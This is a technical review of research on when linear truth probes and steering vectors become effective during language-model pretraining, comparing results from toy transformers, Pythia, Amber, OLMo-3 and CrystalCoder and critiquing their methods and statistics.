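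The main setting ends at 0.91, so the two classes are well but not perfectly separated. Scores fall as the number of facts grows, and the narrowest models stay at chance. Because these are final scores, a lower one could mean that separation began later or that it would level off lower. With 4,096 subjects, each fact appears an eighth as often per step, which could delay learning. There are also no recall figures for this grid, so it is unclear why the models of width 32 failed. They may never have stored the facts, as the theory would predict, or they may have stored them but lacked the capacity for the comparison.

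### Where in the network the signal appears

A probe on the token vectors alone performs at chance because the vector for x' contains no information about the first pair. The attention head then adds roughly the average of what x and y contribute, much as the theory assumes. A probe fitted at this point still performs at chance, and probing works only after the next operation, normalisation.

The trained token vectors show why. Along the direction in which they vary most, each subject's vector is approximately the negative of its answer's vector. A true pair therefore averages to about zero, while a false pair usually leaves something over. Before normalisation the true and false groups have nearly the same centre and differ in how far they spread around it, and normalisation makes that difference linearly readable, as in the theory. (The paper describes the true group as the more spread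 out of the two. Cancellation implies the opposite, so this is probably a slip.)

In the theory, the cancellation happens inside W, but here part of it happens in the token vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues tested how much this matters using 32 subjects and a width of 512, which is large enough for the vectors to be nearly perpendicular. When the token vectors were random and fixed, the block pattern from the theory reappeared. When they were trainable, the pattern partly disappeared and results varied much more between runs.

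Probe results depend heavily on which token is probed. The model already has everything it needs to judge the first pair at the first answer, y, but the final AUROC there is only 0.57 in the main setting. The next token, x', is a randomly chosen subject, so knowing whether the first pair was true doesn't help to predict it, and the one-layer model can do the whole comparison at x'. In four of five runs with three layers, the first layer made the comparison at y and the second copied the result to x'. An experimenter who probed only at y would find a truth signal in most of the three-layer models and almost none in the one-layer ones, although all of them eventually use the truth of the first pair.

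### The same experiment with sentences

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small models on English. They used CounterFact, a set of simple factual statements such as where a person works or which language they speak, and made false versions by swapping in another answer from the same relation. Each training example joins two random statements that are both true or both false, and again 99% of the examples are true. The models are closer to ordinary transformers, with two attention heads and a feedforward block in every layer, and each one trains on a single relation.

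Recall again came first, followed by the linear separation and then by less confident predictions after false statements. In the runs on the "works in" relation, the final layer separated true from false almost perfectly by the end. Recall developed at about the same speed across seeds, relations and model sizes. The runs differed mainly in how quickly the probability of the right answer fell in false examples, so the interval between the two phases varied even among models this similar.

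In the smallest model, the probe's score rose early, dipped, and then rose again. Ravfogel and colleagues call this epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as training continues, but they don't explain why it happened. One possibility is that some answers are more common than others. If many people in the data work in London, a statement that ends in "London" is more likely to be true than one that ends in a city where few of them work, and a probe could detect this before the model has learned anything about individual people. Ravfogel and colleagues report no such early rise in the artificial language, where the wording gives no clue to whether a statement is true. Whatever the cause, a low threshold would place the onset at the first rise, well before the lasting one.

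The description of the models is inconsistent. The set-up lists depths of 2, 5 and 9 layers, but the text attributes the double descent to a one-layer model. The plots for "works in" have "L = 1" in their titles, and the probe's plot has only two curves, one for the token vectors and one for the first layer, so the set-up evidently leaves out a one-layer model. The paper gives no curves for the deeper models, only the statement that the dynamics were the same for every architecture.

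### What the runs leave open

These experiments show that clustered falsehoods are enough to produce a linear truth signal in a small transformer that has stored the facts, without labels or stylistic clues. The signal appears well after the model learns to recall the facts. The experiments don't show that the signal in large models arises this way.

These experiments also don't show that the clustering is necessary. In every run, the truth of the first answer determines the truth of the second, and no published run makes the two independent. Training a model for that comparison would take half an hour. If truth stayed unreadable when falsehoods were scattered at random, that would be good evidence for the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. If it became readable, the signal would more likely be a by-product of storing facts. The failure at ρ = 1 doesn't distinguish between these explanations,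 because that setting removes the false examples altogether, not just their clustering.

The artificial language spreads its errors evenly, so no wrong answer occurs often enough to compete with the right one, whereas real errors repeat. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the correct solution's share of the total probability given to it and every wrong solution the generator could produce. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its data scores 50%.

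When the errors were random, the model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. The smaller models didn't favour the correct solution, although the measure is biased downwards at small sizes. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the models generally showed no preference for the truth. The scores were between 43.5% and 48.8% at all four sizes, and close to 50% once Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. The models did prefer the correct solution to one false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a problem, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

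Krestnikov measured the models' predictions but fitted no truth probes, so the result bears on truth directions only by analogy. But the mechanism in the artificial language depends on the model having stored a right answer that differs from the one in the text. If a myth is as regular and as common as the fact it contradicts, training favors storing both, and comparing the text with memory wouldn't mark the myth as false.

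All 512 facts are also present from the first step and appear equally often, a simplification that affects the timing because it lets the model recall every fact before the truth signal begins. In pretraining, new facts keep appearing and rare ones may occur only a few times in the whole run, so some facts would reach the second phase while the model was still storing others. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is why the two phases overlap in Pythia.

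## Truth probes on the checkpoints of Pythia, Amber and OLMo

The truth signal appeared long after recall in the small models, but the two rose almost together in Pythia-6.9B. Ravfogel and colleagues measured both at 15 of Pythia-6.9B's 154 checkpoints. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, fitted probes to all 360 checkpoints of Amber and describe their study as the first of its kind. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, probed twelve checkpoints of OLMo-3 as a side experiment in their study of how probe error depends on model size and the number of labelled examples.

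The three studies use different statements and use probes to predict different things, so an AUROC of 0.75 in one study doesn't mean the same as in another.

| Model | Study | Statements | What the probe predicts | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | Ravfogel and colleagues | CounterFact | whether the statements before the last one are true | 15, from step 0 to step 143,000 |
| Amber 7B | Qian and colleagues | TruthfulQA | whether an answer is truthful | all 360 |
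| OLMo-3 7B and 32B | Wu and Wei | facts from Wikidata | whether a single statement is true | seven and five, from steps 10,000 and 15,000 |

### Recall and the probe rise together in Pythia

Each input in the Pythia experiment joins four statements from CounterFact, the set of simple facts that Ravfogel and colleagues also used for their small English models. The first three statements are either all true or all false. At each checkpoint, the researchers took three measurements at the last statement. Recall is how often the model's most probable next token is the right answer. The entropy gap is how much more uncertain the model is about that token after false statements than after true ones. The probe's AUROC measures how well it can tell from the activations whether the earlier statements were true or false.

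The table gives the main rows, with each measure's share of its final value. For the probe, the share is calculated from AUROC minus 0.5.

| Step | Billion tokens | Probe AUROC | Share | Recall | Share | Entropy gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.383 | none | 0 | 0% | 0.001 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 0.467 | none | 0.006 | 1% | 0.005 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 0.587 | 26% | 0.242 | 28% | 0.219 | 42% |
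| 5,000 | 10.5 | 0.648 | 45% | 0.435 | 50% | 0.217 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 21 | 0.667 | 50% | 0.547 | 63% | 0.286 | 55% |
| 20,000 | 42 | 0.754 | 77% | 0.655 | 75% | 0.355 | 69% |
| 60,000 | 126 | 0.802 | 91% | 0.772 | 88% | 0.421 | 81% |
| 130,000 | 273 | 0.783 | 85% | 0.858 | 98% | 0.565 | 109% |
| 143,000 | 300 | 0.831 | 100% | 0.875 | 100% | 0.518 | 100% |

All three measures are near zero or at chance until step 1,000 and have clearly started to rise by step 3,000. Pythia shows no long interval between the two like the one in the small models, though these checkpoints may be too far apart to reveal one.

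The rise is also slow. Interpolating linearly between checkpoints, the middle 80% of the probe's gain falls between about step 2,100 and step 58,000. That span covers 39% of the run and a 28-fold increase in training text, so the rise is gradual on both a linear and a logarithmic axis. For recall, the middle 80% of the gain falls between about step 1,700 and step 66,000.

The probe may still lag modestly behind recall. Recall reaches half its final value at step 5,000 and the probe reaches half of its own at step 10,000, so the probe would take twice as many steps. But at step 5,000 the probe is only 0.018 short of its halfway mark, and its scores move by more than that for no visible reason. Its AUROC falls from 0.835 at step 120,000 to 0.783 at step 130,000, and is back at 0.831 by the end of training. Ravfogel and colleagues give one value per checkpoint, without repeated runs or error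 bars, so this dip is the best available guide to the noise.

The comparison with recall also depends on the score from which the probe's gain is counted. The untrained network scores 0.383, and the scores at steps 512 and 1,000 are also below 0.5. These low scores might be chance on a small test set, but they could also come from a flaw in how the statements are divided. If the true version of a context is in the fitting data and the false version, about the same people, is in the test data, a probe that relies on the names will mislabel the false version. This would also lower the later scores. If the gain is counted from 0.383, the probe has made 46% of its gain by step 3,000, when recall has made 28%. If it is counted from 0.5, the probe roughly keeps pace with recall.

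Ravfogel and colleagues' description of the early phase doesn't match their own table. They write that the model "memorizes indiscriminately" up to step 1,000, but recall is 0 at step 512 and 0.6% at step 1,000. They also write that the entropy gap keeps widening after step 80,000, when recall has saturated. The gap does grow from 0.419 to 0.518, but recall still rises from 0.822 to 0.875, which removes 30% of the remaining errors. The probe's gain over the same stretch, from 0.799 to 0.831, is smaller than its dip at step 130,000.

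The entropy gap is the strongest candidate for a sudden change. It rises from 0.005 to 0.219 between steps 1,000 and 3,000, gaining 42% of its final value over 4.2 billion tokens, and then stays flat until after step 5,000. In the small models, the loss of confidence after a false statement appeared late, together with the truth signal, but in Pythia it appears as the model learns its first facts. This early jump may have little to do with truth, because Pythia, like Llama-3-8B, could be continuing the pattern of its context.

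### What the Pythia scores measure

The probe in this experiment has to detect whether the three earlier statements in the context were false, not whether the current one is, so it can use evidence from all three. If the three give equal and independent evidence and the scores follow normal distributions, combining them multiplies the distance between the two classes by √3. An AUROC of 0.831 for the whole context would then correspond to about 0.71 for a single statement, and the 0.587 at step 3,000 to about 0.55. However, the signal has to persist until the last statement, and an ordinary truth probe at the end of each sentence might find more of it.

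Recall is also a loose measure of stored knowledge. CounterFact's relations have few common answers, so a model that answers "French" for every French-sounding name will often be right without having stored anything about the person.

Even so, a rough calculation suggests that something other than missing facts limits the probe. An ideal model would correctly check every statement in the context whose fact it could recall, and guess if it could recall none. At step 3,000, with a recall of 0.242, it could check at least one of the three statements in 56% of contexts, which would give an AUROC of 0.90. The probe's AUROC is 0.587. At the end of training, the ideal AUROC is above 0.999 and the probe's is 0.831. The ideal model would score as low as 0.831 only if it had stored about one fact in six.

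The two curves have nearly the same shape, but at every checkpoint the truth signal is much weaker than the stored facts would allow. The order found in the small models could therefore still hold here. Each fact could become recallable first and contribute to the truth signal later, with the two stages overlapping because the model keeps learning new facts, as Ravfogel and colleagues suggest. The published table can't confirm this because it pools all the facts. Scoring the probe separately on the facts each checkpoint can and can't recall could confirm it.

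Ravfogel and colleagues also found that the signal in Pythia builds up gradually over many layers. They don't say which layer produced the scores in their table. They probably didn't pick the best of the 32 layers using the test data, because the best of 32 would rarely score as low as 0.383 on an untrained network.

### A rise and a plateau in Amber

Amber's evenly spaced checkpoints let Qian and colleagues follow the whole training run. They took statements from the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, labelled each as truthful or not, balanced the two classes and recorded the activation at the last token. They then split the data at random, with 80% for fitting and 20% for testing, and fitted a linear classifier for every layer of every checkpoint. With 32 layers and 360 checkpoints, that makes 11,520 classifiers for truthfulness alone.

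At every layer, accuracy rises early in pretraining and fluctuates after that. It is highest in the middle layers. Of the six layers that Qian and colleagues plot for the first 80 checkpoints, layers 12 and 18 have the highest accuracy, and in the full set the peak is around layer 18. They describe the shape of the curves but set no threshold, so the result doesn't give a training step at which the model starts to separate true from false statements.

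Amber's checkpoints couldn't show a very early separation of true from false statements, because the first one comes after 3.5 billion tokens, about as much text as Pythia has processed by step 1,700. In Pythia, the probe's AUROC passes 0.5 between steps 1,000 and 3,000. If Amber is similar, its first checkpoint falls in the middle of the change.

Qian and colleagues ran the same procedure on four other properties, which they call toxicity, privacy, fairness and robustness, and found the same rise and plateau. The robustness test has little to do with meaning. They changed the case of 5% of the letters, chosen at random, in sentences from film reviews and trained the probe to tell the altered sentences from the originals. If accuracy on this test rises and levels off at roughly the same points in pretraining as accuracy on truthful answers, the early rise may come from something general,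 such as the model's improving grasp of English, rather than from the storage of particular facts.

TruthfulQA makes that reading more plausible. The truthful answer to its questions is often a denial, so a probe can do fairly well by detecting denials. The false answers are things many people believe and write down, so a signal that follows the most common answer in the training text would favor the false answer on some questions.

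The random split of the data is another problem. TruthfulQA has several reference answers for each question, and unless all the answers to a question fall on the same side of the split, the test set will contain near-copies of the probe's training data. This would raise the accuracy at every checkpoint.

Sampling error can explain the fluctuation after the early rise. If each question supplied one truthful and one untruthful answer, the test set would hold about 327 sentences, and an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. Noise of that size would make small real gains later in training hard to see.

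Qian and colleagues worked only with models of about 7 billion parameters, adding some results for OLMo 7B to those for Amber. They say that no larger model with public checkpoints existed. But EleutherAI had released Pythia-12B with all its checkpoints the year before, so Qian and colleagues could have tested whether model size affects the results.

### The mutual-information phases

Qian and colleagues also used a second measure, which needs no classifier. For each sentence they took three things: its activation after the first layer (X), its activation at a later layer (T), and its label (Y). The mutual information I(T, Y) is the amount by which learning T reduces the uncertainty about Y. It is very hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of entries, so they replaced it with a measure of statistical dependence called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. For n sentences,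 one builds a table K of how similar each pair of sentences is in activation and a table L of how similar each pair is in label. The standard estimate is

HSIC = tr(K H L H) / (n − 1)²

where multiplying by H subtracts the averages of the rows and columns, and tr adds up the diagonal. The result is large when sentences with similar activations tend to have the same label.

To observe the beginning of training, Qian and colleagues trained a new copy of Amber from random weights on the text of the first chunk, using the developers' code and settings, and saved it at finer intervals. I(T, X), the dependence between the later layers and the first, rose and then fell. I(T, Y), the dependence between the later layers and the truth labels, kept rising and was highest in the middle layers. Qian and colleagues call the short initial phase "fitting" and the long second one "compression", terms from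 earlier research on much smaller networks. They interpret this as the network first learning to carry information about its input, and later dropping the parts irrelevant to properties such as truthfulness.

The rise in I(T, Y) is consistent with the rise in probe accuracy but isn't independent evidence for it, because both measurements use the same sentences and labels. Any wording cue that helps the classifier also increases I(T, Y).

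The claim about compression is weaker. Qian and colleagues say that I(T, X) starts near zero because the untrained network fails to preserve the relevant information. But each layer of a transformer adds its update to the activation it receives, and random updates don't normally erase what was there, so the true mutual information between the layers of an untrained network should be high. Since HSIC is near zero there, it seems to measure how similarly two layers arrange the sentences rather than how much information one contains about the other. A later fall in HSIC would then mean that the layers arrange the sentences less similarly, not necessarily that information has been lost.

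For the question of timing, the phases add little. The turning point is in I(T, X), which doesn't involve the truth labels at all.

### A slow fall in error in OLMo-3

Wu and Wei built a much larger and stricter test from Wikidata5M, a collection of facts in the form of subject, relation and object, such as (Bruce Darnell, military branch, United States Army). They chose 37 relations in which a subject usually has only one right answer and wrote one sentence template for each. Every fact gives a minimal pair, a true and a false sentence that differ only in the object. For example, the true sentence "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is paired with a false one that uses "United States Marine Corps", the right answer for someone else. No language model wrote or labelled any of the sentences.

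They also discarded facts in which the subject and the answer share a word, and sampled subjects from every level of fame so that the set wouldn't consist mainly of celebrities. They split the data by relation, so the test statements express relations that were absent from the data used to fit the probe. The test set has 36,000 statements. On a balanced set of that size, the AUROC of a probe with no predictive value would typically differ from 0.5 by only about 0.003.

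Wu and Wei kept two test relations in which spelling can still reveal the answer. A classifier that had only the text of the statement reached an AUROC of 0.85 for "given name" and 0.61 for "subclass of". For example, judging "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi" requires no stored facts.

For the checkpoints they used a logistic regression on a single token. They put each statement into the format of a chat message and took the activation at the end of the prompt, on a piece of markup that follows the statement. They fitted the probe at five depths and chose the depth separately for each of three random draws of the training statements. These are the probe errors they state for a million labels:

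| Model and checkpoint | Tokens | Probe error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, step 10,000 | 42 billion | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| 7B, end of stage 1 (step 1,413,814) | 5.9 trillion | 0.151 | 0.849 |
| 7B, end of stage 2 | at most about 6.1 trillion | 0.105 | 0.895 |
| 7B, released base model | | 0.111 | 0.889 |
| 32B, step 15,000 | 126 billion | 0.177 | 0.823 |
| 32B, end of stage 1 (step 656,000) | 5.5 trillion | 0.103 | 0.897 |
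| 32B, released base model | | 0.072 | 0.928 |

Stage 1 is the main run. Its first measured checkpoint comes 0.7% of the way through for the 7B model and 2.3% for the 32B. By then the 7B model's probe has already made 55% of the gain from an AUROC of 0.5 to its score in the released model, and the 32B model's probe has made 75%. The onset therefore comes before any checkpoint in this table, at some unknown point in the first 42 billion tokens for the 7B model and the first 126 billion for the 32B. Without a score for an untrained network, it is also unclear how much of that early gain comes from the spelling cues.

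After the first checkpoint the improvement is slow. Over the rest of stage 1, the 7B model's error falls by a little under half while the amount of text grows 141-fold. If the decline were a straight line on logarithmic axes, each doubling of the text would cut the error by about 9%, and the figure for the 32B model is about the same. The early part of the curve must be steeper, because extending the 7B line backwards at this rate gives an error of 0.5 at about step 130, or 0.6 billion tokens, and Pythia's probe was still at chance after 2.1 billion.

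Wu and Wei found that doubling the size of an OLMo-3 base model multiplies the error of this kind of probe by 0.82, though this estimate rests on only two sizes. Getting the same reduction from more training text would take about two doublings. The larger model's advantage also appears early. After 126 billion tokens (step 15,000 for the 32B model and step 30,000 for the 7B), the 32B model's measured error was 0.177, while the 7B model's would be about 0.25, assuming the even decline described above.

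### The late drop

The error of the 7B model falls by almost a third in stage 2, from 0.151 to 0.105. Stage 2 has 47,684 steps, so if its batches were no larger than those of stage 1, it covers at most 200 billion tokens, or about 3% as much text as stage 1. At the pace of stage 1, that much extra text would have lowered the error by less than 0.001. The released 7B model has a slightly higher error than the model at the end of stage 2. The error of the 32B model also falls after stage 1, from 0.103 to 0.072.

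Developers choose the data for such stages carefully, so the model may simply learn more facts per token. The later training may instead make facts the model has already stored easier to read at the point the probe uses. The results after post-training (the further training that turns a base model into an assistant) favour the second explanation. Wu and Wei probed the post-trained versions of OLMo-3 7B and found that the error with a million labels fell from 0.111 to 0.096, with nearly all of the drop coming after the first step, supervised fine-tuning. With a thousand labels the error fell much more, from 0.21 to between 0.14 and 0.16. Training on sample conversations is unlikely to teach a model thousands of facts about obscure people and ships, but it would certainly change what the model does at the end of a chat message, which is where this probe takes its data.

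A drop in probe error can therefore mean either that the model has stored more facts or that it represents the same facts in a form that a linear probe can use at the chosen token. A recall score at the same checkpoints would help to distinguish the two, but Wu and Wei measured only the probe's performance.

### The onset depends on the number of labels

The number of labelled statements can determine whether a model has an onset at all. With 1,000 labels instead of a million, the released 7B base model has a probe error of 0.21, and the 32B model has 0.15. If the onset is defined as the point where AUROC passes 0.8, the 7B model reaches it some time between step 10,000 and the end of stage 1 when the probe has a million labels. With 1,000 labels, even the finished model scores only 0.79, so it has no onset by this definition.

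Wu and Wei fitted a formula to this effect. For the single-token probe, the error with D labels on a model with N billion parameters is approximately

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B^g / (B^g + (D√N)^g)

E(N) is the floor, the error that remains when labels are plentiful. The error starts at 0.5 with no labels and falls towards the floor, and the last factor is the fraction of that drop still remaining. For OLMo-3, B is 553 and g is 0.597. The error has fallen halfway to the floor when D = B/√N, which is about 200 labels for the 7B model and 100 for the 32B. Larger models need fewer labels to get halfway, and their floor is lower. The formula gives an error of 0.22 for the released 7B model at 1,000 labels, close to the measured 0.21.

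They didn't fit the formula to the checkpoints. If the same constants held for the 7B model at step 10,000, where the error is 0.286 with a million labels, the AUROC would be about 0.65 with 1,000 labels and 0.58 with 100. These estimates are probably optimistic, because smaller models need more labels to approach their error floor and a barely trained model may behave like a small one. An experimenter with 100 labelled statements, a small test set and a threshold of 0.6 would conclude that this checkpoint can't separate true from false statements, although a million labels would give an AUROC of 0.71 on the same activations.

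A small labelled set makes truth seem to emerge later in training than it does, because a probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 coefficients to estimate. A few dozen examples are enough to find the truth direction when truth is a strong feature, but when it is faint, the fit needs many more to average out everything else that varies between the statements. The effect is largest at the early checkpoints, where the signal is weakest.

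The choice of layer has effects of a similar size. Wu and Wei tried every layer in the seven finished models of the Qwen2.5 family, with 100,000 labels. The best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the network, and its error was 0.018 to 0.085 lower than the last layer's. For comparison, OLMo-3 7B gains 0.040 between the end of stage 1 and its release. Amber's best layers, 12 to 18 out of 32, are shallower, at 38% to 56% of the way through. If the best depth moves during training, a curve for one fixed layer would mix the growth of the signal with its movement through the network.

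### The same amount of text

After 42 billion tokens, at step 20,000 in Pythia and step 10,000 in OLMo-3 7B, the probes' AUROCs are 0.754 and 0.714, respectively. These scores are close partly by luck. The Pythia probe has several statements to work with, and by the estimate above it would score about 0.65 with only one. The OLMo-3 probe has a million labels, but it has to handle relations it hasn't met and subjects that few people have heard of. The comparison supports little more than the conclusion that truth is partly, but far from fully, readable at this point in two models from different developers.

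The share of the final value is higher in Pythia (77%) than in OLMo-3 (55%), mainly because Pythia's run is shorter. Pythia stops at 300 billion tokens, which OLMo-3 7B reaches at about step 71,500, a twentieth of the way through stage 1. An onset defined as a fraction of the final score would therefore move later if training had continued, which is a good reason to prefer a fixed threshold.

The choice of statements also affects the shape of the curve. In Amber, accuracy on TruthfulQA levels off early, while in OLMo-3, the error on Wu and Wei's statements is still falling after trillions of tokens. TruthfulQA covers a few hundred well-known misconceptions, and once a model has picked up whatever separates the two kinds of answer, further training adds little. Wu and Wei's statements are about subjects that range from famous to obscure. A model presumably stores rarer and rarer facts as training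 goes on, so at any checkpoint some statements are just becoming possible to judge. Both curves could come from one process, in which truth becomes readable at different times for different facts. If so, an onset applies to a particular set of statements and is a poor guide to the model as a whole.

The published checkpoints could date the rise in probe accuracy much more precisely. Ravfogel and colleagues skipped Pythia's checkpoint at step 2,000, which falls in the interval where the probe first rises above chance. Ai2 has released OLMo-3 7B at step 2,000, after 8.4 billion tokens, while Wu and Wei's first measurement came after five times as many. Running their probe on this earlier checkpoint would show whether the early gain in OLMo-3 comes after the same few billion tokens as in Pythia. Running it on a network with random weights would show how much of the gain comes from spelling.

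## When a truth direction from a checkpoint can steer a model

A probe can succeed on information that the model itself ignores. Steering tests whether the later layers respond to the truth direction. The experimenter takes the difference-of-means direction at one layer, v, and adds a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model writes an answer:

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation, h′ is its replacement and α sets the strength. The same v goes in at every token the model generates, whatever the question.

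In the imaginary network with the truth direction (2, 0), the activation (1.2, 4) scored 2.4, below the cut-off of 4, so the probe classified the statement as false. Adding half the truth direction gives (2.2, 4), which scores 4.4, so the probe now classifies it as true. Whether the model's next word also changes depends on how the later layers use the activation's first number.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) used this idea to make finished models from the LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna families answer more truthfully. With checkpoints, the experimenter also has to choose which model the vector comes from and which model to add it to. If a vector from an early checkpoint steers a finished model, the early checkpoint already had a direction that the finished model responds to. To show that the early checkpoint's own later layers respond to that direction, the experimenter has to steer the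 early checkpoint.

### A vector from halfway through Amber's pretraining

Qian and colleagues took their vector from Amber's checkpoint 179, halfway through pretraining, and added it to AmberChat, the chat model that LLM360 fine-tuned from the finished Amber. They built the vector from half of TruthfulQA's questions and tested AmberChat on the other half. They used two fine-tuned GPT-3 models to score the answers, one for truthfulness and one for informativeness. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with a vector from AmberChat itself.

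| Measure | AmberChat | With vector from checkpoint 179 | With vector from AmberChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful | 0.393 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| TruthfulQA, informative | 0.948 | 0.934 | 0.948 |
| TruthfulQA, combined | 0.373 | 0.684 | 0.662 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.601 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.366 | 0.336 | 0.339 |
| MathQA (mathematics) | 0.259 | 0.242 | 0.248 |
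| RACE (reading) | 0.390 | 0.388 | 0.394 |
| ToxiGen, share of toxic text | 0.092 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| ConfAIde (privacy) | 0.506 | 0.618 | 0.519 |
| StereoSet (stereotypes) | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.458 |
| SST-2 (altered spelling) | 0.576 | 0.523 | 0.537 |

The combined score is the truthful rate multiplied by the informative rate. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 407 questions, on which AmberChat gave 160 truthful answers without steering, 298 with the halfway vector and 284 with its own vector. The 14-question gap between the vectors is about one standard error, so the halfway vector worked about as well as AmberChat's own.

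The drops are small in absolute terms, but guessing on MMLU's four-option questions scores 0.25, so the fall from 0.366 to 0.336 removes about a quarter of AmberChat's margin over guessing. The fall also suggests that the vector doesn't improve the model's factual knowledge in general.

The vector is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answers. There are two possible explanations for the 138 additional truthful answers. Either AmberChat had already stored the correct answers but repeated myths anyway, or truthful answers to TruthfulQA share a form that the vector encourages. That form could be denial, as Joshi and colleagues suspected when fine-tuning Alpaca on truthful answers produced a similar increase.

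Another possibility is that the steered model evades questions. When asked what happens if a penny dropped from the Empire State Building hits you, it answered in one setting that you would be injured, and under stronger steering that "you would not be able to answer this question". Qian and colleagues limited the steering strength by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. AmberChat scores 4.5 and they accepted anything under 6, so the evasive answer, at 5.35, was within the limit. The informative rate barely changed, which counts against evasion as the main cause, but that rate also depends on a model's judgement, and Qian and colleagues list their reliance on GPT-3 as a limitation.

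In a similar experiment on OLMo 7B, steering with a vector from checkpoint 279 raised the fine-tuned version's combined score from 0.458 to 0.646. Each of the two models was tested with a vector from one chosen checkpoint, which shows that a useful direction exists by that checkpoint but not how much earlier it formed.

The evidence on timing comes from Qian and colleagues, who sampled checkpoints across Amber's pretraining and found a "relatively strong" linear correlation between a checkpoint's probe accuracy and AmberChat's performance when steered with that checkpoint's vector. AmberChat is the model being steered in every case, so the correlation can't come from early checkpoints being worse at answering questions. But Amber's probe accuracy rises early and then fluctuates, so much of the variation in accuracy probably comes from the first few checkpoints. The correlation may show little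 more than that vectors from the very start of training steer badly.

Studies of finished models, which don't compare checkpoints, also support the link between separation and steering. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that datasets are more steerable when their positive and negative activations lie further apart. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports the same relation across model families after controlling for major confounders. Braun and colleagues also found that steering often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual examples, even when the average effect was positive. An average such as AmberChat's can therefore hide questions on which steering made the answers worse.

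### Steering each checkpoint with its own vector

She, Li and colleagues (2025) steered checkpoints of CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model from LLM360, in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (published as *Linear Steerability in Language Models*). They used a checkpoint from every 15,000 steps, or about every 7% of the run. They fine-tuned each one briefly on conversations, because the raw checkpoints answered prompts with unrelated text. Then they extracted a vector from each checkpoint and added it to that checkpoint's last ten layers.

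The Intervention Detector, the method used by She and colleagues, takes pairs of contrasting prompts and computes the difference between the two prompts' last-token activations in each pair. It then finds the direction along which these differences vary most. A new prompt's score is the dot product of its activation with that direction. The researchers look for the checkpoint at which this score jumps most sharply from one layer to the next.

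The experiments tested steering towards six emotions, so they bear on truth only by analogy. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training and then had a strong one, although the model could express anger in response to a prompt well before that. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later, and only weakly.

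The experiments most closely related to truth use four multiple-choice tests. Steering towards the right answer lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at late ones.

| Test | Subject | Point in training when steering starts to help | Point of the detector's largest jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBQA | science facts | 65% | 63% |
| RACE | reading comprehension | 90% | 93% |
| ARC Easy | science questions | 98% | 100% |
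| ARC Challenge | harder science questions | 99% | 99% |

The two columns match closely, but there are only four pairs, and three of them fall in the last tenth of training. On ARC Easy, the jump comes after steering has begun to work, so it couldn't have been used to predict when steering would work. For both ARC tests, the benefit appears only at the final checkpoint.

### Right answers are not the same as true statements

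She and colleagues call the concept behind these tests factual or commonsense, but the tests measure whether the model picks the right option out of four. A truth direction has to separate single statements, with no options to compare. In RACE, the right answer depends on a passage the model has just read, so a model can do well without having stored any of the facts. She and colleagues caution that their vector may represent the model's attempt to answer such questions correctly, and may not correspond to truthfulness.

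Some of the vector may also encode the words "true" and "false" in the question. The prompt ends by asking for the probability that the statement is true, factual or correct when the answer is right, and false, wrong or incorrect when the answer is wrong. The two prompts would therefore produce different activations at the last token even in a model with no knowledge of science.

It is also unclear how adding one fixed vector could improve multiple-choice answers. If the layers after the intervention were linear, the vector would add the same four numbers to the scores of options A to D on every question. That could make the model favour C, but it would improve accuracy only if some letters were correct more often than others. Any other gain has to come from the nonlinear parts of the last few layers, for instance by making the model rely more on an answer it has already computed.

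### Separable early, steerable late?

Together, the Amber probes and the CrystalCoder experiments suggest that truth becomes readable early in pretraining but steerable only towards the end. Neither study tests this, because Qian and colleagues never steered a pretraining checkpoint along a truth direction and She and colleagues never trained a probe on labelled statements. She and colleagues argue instead that separation and steerability emerge at the same time.

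The two studies disagree about when separation appears, partly because they detect it differently. A trained probe uses the labels to find any direction that divides the statements, even a faint one. The Intervention Detector uses the direction of greatest variation, so it finds a concept only once that concept accounts for more variation than any other difference between the prompts. In CrystalCoder, that direction's share of the variation grows steadily over training. A probe might well have succeeded on the same activations much earlier.

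Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found that steering works almost from the start of pretraining. They studied four character traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in OLMo-3 7B. At each of 17 checkpoints, they asked the model to continue text about a person with a given trait and about one with the opposite trait. A judge model discarded continuations that were incoherent or didn't show the trait. The vector was the difference between the average activations of the remaining continuations in the two groups.

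Steering worked after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. Its effect was three to ten times that of random vectors or vectors from shuffled labels, whose effects stayed near zero. Humour was barely steerable even by the end of pretraining, so the traits become steerable at different times, as the emotions did in CrystalCoder.

The vectors from the earliest usable checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, even though their cosine similarity to the final vectors was only about 0.3. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, so 0.3 is a rough match but well above chance. This makes the result with Amber's halfway vector less surprising.

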